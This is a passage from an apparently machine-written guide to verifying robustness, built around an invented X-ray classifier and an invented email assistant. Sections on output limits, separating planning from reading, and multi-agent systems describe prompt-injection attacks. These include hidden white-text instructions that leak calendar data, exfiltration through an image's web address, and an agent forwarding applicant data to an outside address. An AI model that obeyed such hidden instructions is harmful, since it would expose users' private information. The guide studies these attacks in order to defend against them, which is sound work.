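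Provision 5.2.3-3 of ETSI's standard says that developers and operators "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using", but does not specify which evaluations. A sensible rule is to rerun any test whose result could depend on the team's own inputs, prompts, settings or permissions. For a bought-in classifier, these are the tests of baseline sensitivity and false alarms on the hospital's images, of each perturbation that has a threshold, and of performance for each scanner and group of patients. For the assistant, they are the tests of ordinary replies, disclosure of private appointments and hostile emails, all run with the planned prompts and access to a test mailbox and calendar. A vendor's result for the bare model cannot replace these tests, because the vendor ran it without access to a calendar. The team can accept the vendor's scores for general knowledge or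 arithmetic, because the assistant hardly depends on these abilities.

Rerunning the tests is usually practical. If the team sends each of 299 hostile emails ten times and a run takes 20 seconds, the whole set takes about 17 hours, or much less in parallel. The team can run the tests on each shortlisted model before signing a contract.

### When the supplier updates the model

A model update can invalidate these results even if the team's own code stays the same. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It also recommends that they help operators evaluate changes, for instance through early access or versioned interfaces, which let a customer stay on a fixed version for a time. These are only recommendations, so a team that depends on them should put them in the contract. Operators must tell users before updating a model.

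An update that improves security needs the same tests as any other. Dai and colleagues found that when they trained image classifiers further against a new attack, the classifiers lost some of their protection against earlier ones. Adding a penalty during training reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. Their results do not directly cover language models, but a vendor that retrains its model to stop a newly reported trick could cause a similar loss. The team should therefore keep its old hostile emails and rerun them all.

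The old and new versions of the classifier may each miss 80 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, but in different patients, so comparing only the totals can hide a change. The team should run both versions on the same images and have a radiologist look at the cases that only the new version misses. It should also check the flagging threshold, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in the new version.

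The design should lock the model version in use, name the person who approves a change, and keep the previous version available for as long as the supplier allows. The most important detail is how much notice the supplier gives before retiring a version. If the full set of tests and repairs takes six weeks and the supplier gives only 30 days' notice, the team will at some point have to use an untested model or go without one.

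## Checking the measures around the model

Even a well-trained classifier will miss some collapsed lungs, and no vendor can guarantee that a language model will ignore every hidden instruction. The measures around the model limit the harm from such errors by checking its inputs, restricting its outputs, and bringing in another component or a person when it fails.

ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, but lets them decide the details. For each measure, the team should specify what triggers it, what it does, how quickly it acts and how it can fail. The table does this for the two invented examples, with invented time limits.

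| Measure | Trigger | Response | Time limit | How the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | An X-ray arrives with no age or scanner model | Decline the image and pass it to a radiologist | 1 second | A wrong age passes the check |
| Out-of-domain detection | An image differs too much from the training images | The same | 5 seconds | It declines difficult but valid images |
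| Redundant component | The main server gives no answer | A standby server takes over | 30 seconds | Both servers run the same faulty update |
| Output limit | The assistant tries to send an eleventh message within an hour | Hold the message | Before sending | An attacker stays within the limit |
| Safe fallback | The classifier returns no result | Put the image in the ordinary queue, marked "not analysed" | 2 minutes after arrival | Staff read a missing flag as a clean result |
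| Handover to a person | The classifier declines an image, or a draft reply contains private data | A named person decides | 30 minutes for an image, one day for a draft | Nobody is on duty, or the person approves without looking |
| Restricted permissions | The assistant requests an action it has no right to take | Refuse and log the request | Immediately | An administrator widens the permission to settle a complaint |

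Time limits are easy to forget. If the standby server takes over only when the main one reports a fault, a main server that hangs without reporting one will hold up every image waiting to be processed.

### Input validation and out-of-domain detection

Input validation applies fixed rules before the model runs. The classifier's rules might reject images that come from a fourth scanner model or are the wrong size. The assistant's rules might strip out white text and non-printing characters, which a language model can read but a person cannot see. Such rules need little computation and are predictable, but they only catch problems that someone thought of. For example, an age rule stops a child's X-ray if the recorded age is correct, but not if a clerk has typed 41 instead of 4.

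An out-of-domain detector can catch some of the rest. A common type compares the signals an image produces inside the model with those the training images produced, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit set by the designers. A lower limit catches more out-of-domain images but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose the invented classifier's detector checks 10,000 X-rays a day, 20 of them out of domain. It detects 90% of those 20 and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others.

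- True alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Share of alarms that are real: 18 / 218 ≈ 8%, or about one in twelve

False alarms far outnumber real ones because out-of-domain images are so rare, even though the detector's error rates look good. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, the checks take more than three and a half hours a day, and the detector still misses two out-of-domain images a day.

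False alarms can also harm patients. If 2% of images show a collapsed lung, about four of the 200 wrongly declined images will show one, and those patients lose the flag that would have moved them up the queue. The number could be higher, because a detector is likely to classify images of patients in bed as unusual, and those patients are often the sickest. The team therefore needs to set a limit on the share of valid images the system may decline, overall and for each scanner and position. Without this limit, the system could reach 92% sensitivity by declining the hard cases.

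### How staff respond to frequent false alarms

Hospitals have long experience with alerts that are usually wrong, mostly from software that warns doctors about prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission. Of these, 92% were clinically insignificant, almost the same as the share of false alerts in the X-ray example. The centre replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it better.

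A doctor who overrides an alert may still have considered it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of warnings about high blood pressure, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and the most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement. A hospital that only counts overrides could mistake sensible behaviour for carelessness. Still, it is probably too optimistic to rely on staff to treat the twelfth alarm as seriously as the first.

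The team can make the detector less sensitive. If it caught 70% of out-of-domain images and raised false alarms on 0.2% of the others, it would give 14 true alarms and 20 false ones a day. About two in five alarms would be real, but the detector would miss six out-of-domain images a day instead of two. Whether that is better depends on how much harm those six could do. A knee X-ray labelled as a chest will puzzle the radiologist but do little harm, while a confident wrong result on a child's X-ray could do a lot.

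Fixed rules also change the calculation. Suppose 12 of the 20 images are children's X-rays and the age rule stops them all. That leaves eight for the original detector to find. It catches about seven and still raises 200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 29 is real. The team should work out what the detector adds after the fixed rules have run.

The figures of 90% and 2% are assumptions, and the team has to measure its own rates. Detection rates apply only to the kinds of image in the test. The team should therefore keep at least one kind, such as images from a fourth scanner, out of all its tuning and use it only in the final test.

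### Redundant checks and shared failures

Designers often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose an image-quality filter and an out-of-domain detector each miss 5% of bad images. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad images. But if the detector misses half of the images that the filter missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times as many.

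Two checks tend to fail together when they have something in common, such as training images, a wrongly compressed input file, or a supplier who updates both on the same night. For example, two servers running the same model protect against a broken power supply but give the same wrong answer to the same X-ray. Different suppliers and methods make independence more plausible, but the team still has to test for it.

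The direct test is to run both checks on the same bad images and count how many of those the filter missed the detector also misses. Out of 1,000 bad images, the filter should miss about 50. If the checks are independent, the detector should miss two or three of these 50, and it would miss six or more less than 4% of the time. Six or more misses therefore suggest that the checks are not independent.

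Even if the detector misses only two of the 50 images, its true miss rate on such images could be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. The team can then claim a joint miss rate of roughly 0.6%, but not 0.25%. This figure does not apply to attacks, because an attacker will look for an input that passes both checks.

A second check also adds false alarms. If either check can decline an image and each wrongly declines 2% of valid ones, together they decline nearly 4%, or about 400 a day.

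A radiologist who reads every X-ray may not be an independent check on the classifier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

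The researchers had invented the suggestions, and in practice a system that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. Experience may also protect readers better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. False AI findings made inexperienced readers much less likely to call a scan unremarkable (23% of readings, down from 63%), while the rate for very experienced readers did not change. The study had only three readers at each experience level, so it is weak evidence that false findings do not sway experts.

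For the invented classifier, the remedy is to let the radiologist record a finding before seeing the classifier's result. The flag can still move an image up the queue, though the radiologist may then guess why it came early. If recording the finding first is too slow for the hospital, the team should not multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.

### Output limits and restricted permissions

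An output limit restricts what the model can produce, whatever its input. The classifier may return only "flag", "no flag" or "declined". The assistant may send at most ten messages an hour, which also limits the number of messages exchanged if two assistants start replying to each other.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends strict formats wherever free text is unnecessary. Ordinary software can enforce a format even if an attacker controls the model. For example, a field that accepts only dates will reject an appointment's title, but it can still accept the wrong date.

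Text that looks harmless can also leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a prompt injection made Google's chatbot Bard leak data. They also describe an attack that works even when the model has no permission to send anything. The model's reply includes an image whose web address contains the stolen data, and the user's computer sends the data to that address when it loads the image. An assistant that only writes drafts could leak appointments this way as soon as the user opened a draft, so the output filter should remove images and links that the user did not add.

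Permissions limit the harm further. Under ETSI's rule, the assistant gets only the access it needs. To find a time for a meeting, it needs to know when the user is free but not what the appointments are, so withholding those details keeps them private. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the same restriction for a booking assistant, but for a different reason. Other people can write the descriptions of calendar events, and a model that never reads them cannot follow instructions hidden there.

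The white-text attack requires both the contents of the calendar and a way to send them to a stranger. If either is missing, the attack fails even when the model follows all the hidden instructions. A reviewer can list the assistant's permissions and ask what an attacker could do with each pair.

Restrictions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates a program's tools so that they cannot do damage, as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. An administrator under pressure may grant full access to the mailbox to make one new feature work. The team should therefore name the person who may widen permissions, and repeat the threat analysis whenever one is widened.

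### Safe fallback

A fallback is the state the system enters when it cannot do its job. For the classifier, it is the hospital's old routine, in which radiologists read images in the order they arrive. This is safe only while the hospital has enough radiologists to work that way. If the hospital reduces staff over the years because the classifier saves time, the fallback becomes less safe even though nobody has changed the software.

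A simulator study of sleeping drivers includes an example of a well-specified fallback. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) had a simulated car wake its driver with a spoken request to take over within 30 seconds. A warning tone followed every five seconds and became continuous after 25 seconds. If the driver had not responded after 30 seconds, the car stopped. The sequence specifies a trigger, a response, a time limit and what happens if the driver does nothing. By contrast, the designers of the car in Tempe gave the operator one second to act but no alert when that second began.

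Stopping can be dangerous. The simulated road was straight and had no other traffic, but a car that stops on a busy motorway creates a hazard. The assistant's equivalent of stopping is to send nothing, which is usually harmless but could leave an urgent message unanswered. Its fallback should therefore tell the user which messages are waiting.

ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. For the assistant, this means keeping earlier versions of the prompts, filters and settings, and knowing how long it takes to return to them. Deliberately breaking a component (fault injection) can later show whether the fallback starts when it should.

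### Do people take over when alerted?

Most of the measurements come from cars that drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

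Some drivers need far longer than average to take over, so a time limit based on the average will be too short for them. Researchers who compared time limits mostly recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. From these recommendations, Liang and colleagues calculate an average margin of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments, but some of the studies they review suggest it is too short. However, drivers may mistake very early alerts for false alarms.

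Reaching the controls in time does not guarantee a good decision. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) had drivers in a simulator read a text for about six minutes while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. Two faster cars were coming up in the other lane. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 63 avoided a collision and 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars.

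The researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers about evenly in an earlier study, so the 44% is not a general failure rate. The reason for the crashes is more useful to a designer. The first fast car entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the alert, about when an average driver starts to steer, so a driver who had not already checked the mirror could no longer see the car in it.

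An alert should give the person the information they need to decide. "Image declined: the recorded age is 41 but the bones look like a child's" is much more useful to a radiologist than "Error 14". The radiologist has minutes rather than seconds to respond, so reaction time matters less than whether anyone is there. The design should specify who receives declined images at three in the morning, and whom the system calls if nobody opens one within 30 minutes.

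### Keeping a stranger's text away from decisions

The measures so far limit what the email assistant can do after an attack has succeeded. Its designers can also arrange the system so that text from a stranger never decides which actions the assistant takes. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, once an agent (a model that can act through tools) has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

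| Pattern | How it works | Use for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Safe, but it could send only standard replies |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | An email cannot add an action but can alter the text of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each document and returns an answer in a strict format | Good for sorting mail |
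| Dual LLM | A planning model with tools never sees untrusted text, and a reading model without tools does | Suits most replies |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a short program, which then runs on the untrusted text | The same, with more complex tasks |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Little help, since the user is not the attacker |

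For an assistant that handles email and calendars, they consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. They expect these to reduce usefulness only slightly, because a stranger's message should rarely determine what the assistant does. But in their examples the user gives the instruction, such as "reply to this email". The invented assistant responds to incoming mail, so what it needs to look up depends on what the sender asks. Its developers would have to define a few kinds of reply in advance, such as "offer a free time", and pass everything else to the user.

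### Planning, reading and tracking where data came from

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It separates planning from reading and also tracks the source of every piece of data. In the invented assistant, a similar design could handle a request for a meeting like this:

1. Before anyone opens the email, the planning model writes a short program from the developers' instruction to offer a free time.
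2. The reading model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the day that the sender asks about. The program rejects any answer that is not a date.
3. The program asks the calendar when the user is free that day.
4. The reading model drafts a reply.
5. The software that runs the program has labelled each value with its source. It checks whether a reply based on calendar data may go to this recipient.
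6. If the rules allow it, the program sends the reply. Otherwise it asks the user.

The white-text attack fails because the program contains no step that fetches the week's appointments, and an email cannot add one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can still influence what the reading model writes. The hidden text could therefore put a false statement, or an instruction aimed at the recipient, into the draft. Separation protects the choice of actions but not the content of the reply, which needs its own checks.

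The checks on data have weaknesses as well. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's rules as "temporally local". If each check covers only the current action, a stranger who asks about one day per message could learn the whole week from five replies that are each permissible.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a subtler gap in CaMeL. CaMeL labels a value as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret without carrying the label. The paper presents a design that tracks such cases, with machine-checked proofs that it does.

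A combination of safe parts can also be unsafe. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent correctly treated this text as untrusted data, but then pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the data to the outside address.

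Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by having agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. A reviewer of the invented assistant should ask for the same separation if the team plans to use different agents for mail and calendar.

### How much usefulness the protection costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, while keeping "comparable task performance". Later tests confirm the security but often show a much larger loss of usefulness than this suggests.

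In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL again stopped every attack and completed about 30% of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as the same model without protection. Both papers present rival systems, so their researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

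Peters-Gill and colleagues report more favourable results, though one of the researchers also worked on CaMeL. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and their extension reduced it to zero. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. These losses remained even though the researchers had first added exact descriptions of what each tool returns, which the original tool descriptions left out. The planning model needs this information because it writes its program before it sees any data. A team that adopts such a design should plan for the same work.

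Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules on where data may go, so their figures cover only the separation of planning from reading. Garby and colleagues report that turning those rules on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. Their own system, with its rules on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without them, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. *APPA* (2026) reports 176 to 180 of 200 tasks completed, depending on the model, and no successes in 600 attacks. Tracking data therefore does not seem to inherently cause the large drop in completed tasks seen in the earlier tests, although banking tasks and test offices are only a rough guide to a real mailbox.

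A team should choose a model that resists attacks, but also use a design that limits the harm if an attack succeeds. Newer models resist many attacks even without such a design. GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and *APPA* left out AgentDojo because the strongest models already resist its standard attacks. But these are fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model they tried.

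The loss of usefulness also affects security, because users who find the assistant too restrictive will ask for wider permissions or switch to a tool without these protections. The team should therefore set a minimum share of ordinary emails that the protected assistant must handle, alongside its limit on disclosures.

### Approval before sending

The last safeguard is to have the user approve each message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a light burden on a desktop computer but a heavier one through a voice interface. They also warn that even a careful user can miss data hidden in non-printing characters. Skipping approval for messages to colleagues could let an attacker write to one in the user's name and ask them to approve a payment.

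Evidence from programming partly answers the earlier question of whether users still read drafts after two hundred harmless ones. Claude Code, an assistant that writes software, asks permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading, because most of the commands are probably safe.

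According to the software blog Hyrax, people in a test by Anthropic stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the classifier. Email users may also read a message to a client more carefully than a line of code. Even so, a design that relies on user approval to stop most attacks needs evidence from its own users.

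Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. This suggests asking for approval less often and for more important decisions. If the invented assistant sends 40 replies a day and only three contain calendar data or go to a new address, the user could approve just those three. The labels on the data make it possible to select them. The approval screen should show the recipient, the full text without hidden characters, and the source of each private detail.

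Where developers rely on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires them to verify and maintain the technical measures that support that oversight. For the assistant, this includes checking what happens when the user does not respond. A draft that waits too long should expire unsent, because a system that sends it after a day of silence is acting without the user's approval.

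## Reviewing and testing a design before the system is built

By this point the team has a list of conditions, thresholds and planned measures. Reviewers can find many gaps and contradictions by reading it, but some questions need a small trial, such as whether a model trained on images from two scanners also works on images from a third. The review should come first, because it takes only a few days and often shows which trials are worth running.

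### How to run a design review

ISO/IEC's specification on testing AI systems refers teams to ISO/IEC 20246, a general standard on reviewing documents and other work products. Applied to the two invented systems, the X-ray classifier and the email assistant, a review might go like this:

1. A week ahead, the designers send out the domain description, the hazard list and threat model, the thresholds, the data plan, a diagram of the architecture, and a short note on each measure with its evidence. They also list what they have not decided. After that they leave the documents alone, so that everyone reads the same version.
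2. Each reviewer reads alone and writes down findings before talking to the others.
3. At the meeting, someone outside the design team takes the chair and goes through the measures one by one. The designers may explain, but they don't decide whether a finding counts.
4. The chair sorts the findings into those that block the design, those that need a fix by a given date, and those that only need noting.
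5. Someone other than the author of a fix checks that it works. If the fix alters another measure, the reviewers look at that measure again.

Reviewers must be free to say that the design is not ready. They should not judge parts they designed themselves, or report to a manager whose deadline depends on the answer. But complete outsiders may know too little to notice problems, so a mixed group works better, such as a radiologist from another department, a radiographer who uses the scanners, a network engineer and an external security tester. In a small company, two teams can review each other's designs. A vendor can answer questions about its language model but should not judge the answers.

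The wording of the questions matters a good deal. Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, recommended questions that reviewers can answer only by working with the design. "Is the fallback adequate?" is too easy to answer with a yes. These are harder:

| Measure | Question for the reviewer | Finding that would change the design |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that declines children's X-rays | What does the scanner write when it does not know the age? | It writes 99, so the rule accepts the image |
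| Standby server | What does it share with the main server? | Both load the model from the same disk |
| Assistant cannot read appointment details | Which other tools return them? | The mail search also finds calendar invitations |
| User approves each reply | What does the approval screen show on a phone? | It cuts off the recipient's address |

A finding should state the fault, its consequence and what would resolve it. Designers can do little with "The age rule is weak," but they can act on "The scanner writes 99 for an unknown age, so a child can pass as an adult. The fault is resolved when the rule rejects 99 and a test image confirms it."

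### How many faults reviews find

In their list of findings on software defects, Boehm and Basili reported that peer reviews caught between 31% and 93% of defects in different studies, with a median of about 60%. A review at that median misses about 40% of defects, so a review that finds nothing is weak evidence that a design is sound. It may only mean that the reviewers rushed.

The way reviewers read a document also affects how well they find faults. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had 48 graduate students in teams of three inspect two requirements documents. Some students read without instructions, some used a general checklist, and some had a scenario that told them to look for a particular kind of fault. Those with scenarios found faults at a higher rate and were no worse at finding faults outside their scenario.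 The general checklist did not help. Team meetings did not raise the number of faults found either, because the new faults found in meetings only offset those that individuals had found and the team then dropped. A repeat of the experiment with 18 professional developers gave the same pattern.

Each reviewer of the classifier should have a separate task. One could follow an image from the scanner to the radiologist, another could look for anything that treats scanner C differently, and a third could look for ways to attack the system. The team should keep each reviewer's notes, since good findings can get lost in a meeting.

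These studies concern ordinary software, so their percentages apply only partly to AI. According to the literature review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), the main testing and verification activities in the safety standard IEC 61508-3, including the evaluation of the architecture, remain valid for control software that contains neural networks. The review does not count the defects these activities find. The percentages from ordinary software are a reasonable guide for reviewing a data plan, a permission list or a fallback rule, because these are much like ordinary design documents. But no document can show how a network will respond to images from a new scanner, because that behaviour comes from training, so the team has to find out by trial.

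### The analysis methods in ISO/IEC 42119-3

The draft specification 42119-3 from ISO/IEC (2025), *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, describes three groups of methods that complement testing: formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC sent the draft back to the committee in October 2025, after a first vote, and ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026. The account below is based on the 2025 version, and details may have changed.

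Evaluation covers statistical measures, benchmarks and methods of explaining a model's output. A calibration check, which takes little effort to run on a pilot, compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. If the pilot classifier scores 100 images from each scanner at about 0.9, roughly 90 in each group should show a collapsed lung. If only 60 do on scanner C, the same score corresponds to a lower probability of a collapsed lung on that scanner, and the design needs a correction or a separate flagging threshold for C.

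### Whether the classes are far enough apart

A team can check the separability of its classes using only labelled data, without a model. Classes are separable in this sense when their examples are far enough apart that a perturbation cannot make an example of one class look like an example of another. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on formal methods for neural networks, lists "checking separability" among the tasks for design and development.

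Suppose the closest two images from different classes are a distance 2*r* apart. By the triangle inequality, an image changed by less than *r* is still more than *r* from every image of the other class, so a rule that picks the class of the nearest known image would still be right. Distances are more useful to a designer when they show that a requirement is impossible. If two images of different classes are 10 apart and the model must withstand every change of up to 6, the image halfway between them is 5 from each. The model would have to give that image two different answers, so no model can meet the requirement.

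*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in four image collections and found the classes far enough apart in all four, apart from a handful of noisy examples. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the usual attack may shift each pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps, while even the closest training images from different classes differ by 54 steps in at least one pixel. Robust training often lowers ordinary accuracy. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that some researchers consider this loss inevitable, while others reply that a model can be accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. The 2020 measurements favour the second position, at least for small changes to clean pictures.

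*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that a good linear classifier can exist and still be hard to find. When the classes are only just separated by the required distance, the number of examples needed to find a robust classifier can grow with the number of input dimensions, even where an accurate one is easier to find. With some extra distance between the classes, that dependence disappears. Medical images have many dimensions, so a small pilot may produce a model that looks accurate but is not yet robust.

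Distance in pixels is also a poor measure for X-rays. Two healthy patients of different build can differ in nearly every pixel, while a small lung collapse adds one thin line. The team can instead compare the signals that each image produces inside a pretrained model. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, includes work that explains a model's vulnerability by how close together classes lie in that internal space.

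The most informative step is to show a radiologist the 50 closest pairs of images with opposite labels. Some labels will be wrong, and the team can correct them. If the radiologist can tell two images apart at full size but not at the planned input size, the designers should enlarge the input. If nobody can tell the two images apart at any size, the front view lacks the information, and the system should pass such images to a person or ask for another view. Finding no close pairs is much less informative, because a larger collection may contain closer ones.

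This check is about the data, unlike the separability metrics in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, which apply to a trained network.

### Pilot models and removing one measure at a time

A pilot is a small, quick version of the planned model. It will be less accurate than the final model, so its absolute scores are of limited use, but the team can compare several pilots that differ in one respect.

Ablation is a comparison of this kind, in which the team removes one measure and looks at what changes. Suppose the classifier's design includes noisy copies of the training images as well as a program that removes noise before the model runs. The pilots give these invented results on noisy images:

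| Pilot | Sensitivity under noise |
|---|---|
| Both measures | 86% |
| No noisy training copies | 84% |
| No noise removal | 85% |
| Neither | 72% |

Removing both measures loses 14 points, but removing only one loses little because the other still provides most of the benefit. The team could drop the noise removal and lose about one point, but it should not drop both. When two measures address the same condition, the team therefore needs a run without either of them, since removing one at a time would make both seem to contribute little.

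A difference of one or two points may be due to chance, so the team should train each version several times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines, among other things, the model's starting values and the order of the training images. If removing a measure makes no difference in any combination of measures, the team should drop it, unless it guards against a condition the pilot did not test.

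For the invented assistant, ablation means sending the same hostile emails to a test mailbox with one safeguard switched off at a time. If attacks succeed only when the text filter is off, the other safeguards are not stopping them, and the design depends on that filter alone.

### Simulation

The 42119-3 draft recommends simulation mainly for systems that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. In a simulation, engineers can stage dangerous or rare events safely, repeat them, and vary one condition at a time. According to the draft, teams can use formal methods from early in a project but simulation only once they have a prototype.

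A team can simulate the work around the model much earlier than it can run simulations with the model itself, because it needs only assumed rates. For example, a radiologist must open any image the classifier declines within 30 minutes. If the radiologist on duty checks the list every 45 minutes and images arrive evenly, a third of them wait too long. Improving the detector won't shorten these waits, so the design needs a phone call to alert the radiologist or a second reader. A fuller simulation would add busy mornings, breaks and nights with one person on duty.

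Simulated conditions can differ from real ones in important ways. As with data augmentation, robustness to artificial changes is a poor guide to robustness to natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness often did not carry over from artificial changes to natural ones. Real conditions also change after the simulation. The 42119-3 draft gives the example of self-driving cars that engineers tested among human drivers and that will later share the road with many other self-driving cars.

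The team can measure the gap between simulated and real data for at least one condition. If the pilot loses 2 points on images with artificial noise but 7 on images that came from the scanner noisy, the simulated noise is too mild or of the wrong kind, and the team should correct it before relying on any other result from the same simulation program. Emails invented to test the assistant are usually too tidy. Real ones contain quoted threads, signatures and half-finished sentences, so some of the test emails should come from volunteers' mailboxes, with their permission and with private details removed.

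### Faults injected into a mock-up

Fault injection, the deliberate breaking of a component, doesn't require a working model. For the classifier, a developer can write a stand-in program that returns fixed answers and connect it to a copy of the hospital's image queue. Draft 24029-3 allows for this sort of check where robustness depends on handing over to a person, as an assessment can examine whether the system recognises the conditions for the handover.

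| Injected fault | Expected reaction | Result that would change the design |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-in never answers | The image joins the ordinary queue, marked "not analysed" | The image waits indefinitely, or appears without the mark |
| It answers after ten minutes | The flag still reaches the radiologist, or the system reports it as late | The flag attaches to an X-ray already read, and nobody sees it |
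| It returns the previous patient's answer | The system rejects the mismatch | The wrong patient moves up the queue |
| The detector declines every image | Staff get one alert about the detector | Staff get thousands of alerts about images |

The best stand-in for the email assistant's language model is a program that obeys every instruction it finds in an email, which a developer can write in an afternoon. If this program cannot leak an appointment from the test mailbox, the limits around the model hold even when the model fails completely. Otherwise, the design relies on the model's own resistance to hidden instructions, and the team learns this before choosing a vendor.

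The mock-up must have the same connections and permissions as the planned system. Developers often give a mock-up full access to save time, or give it no access at all. In both cases, the test results apply only to the mock-up.

### Formal verification of small components

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a component has a stated property for every permitted input. ISO/IEC 24029-2 lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion. A tiny network can illustrate how this works. For a brightness *x* between 0 and 1, it computes

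*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, *x*), *s* = 0.2 + *a* − *b*

and raises a flag if *s* is above zero. Because *a* and *b* cancel, *s* is always 0.2, and the flag always goes up.

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with ranges. Here *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so the computed range for *s* is −0.8 to 1.2. This range is correct but too wide, because the ranges for *a* and *b* don't record that the two are equal. The method therefore cannot rule out a negative score, and the result is "no conclusion".

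A solver keeps the exact equations. It looks for an *x* that satisfies 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, the equations above, and the opposite of the desired property, *s* ≤ 0. No such *x* exists, which proves the property. If one existed, the solver would return it as a counterexample.

Exact verification can take a lot of computing time. Each max(0, ·) function is either active or inactive, so a network with 30 of them can have up to 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion, and a large image model has millions of these functions. The 42119-3 draft notes that verifying deep networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Language models are even harder to verify, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 identifies the layers that relate each word to the others as the most difficult part.

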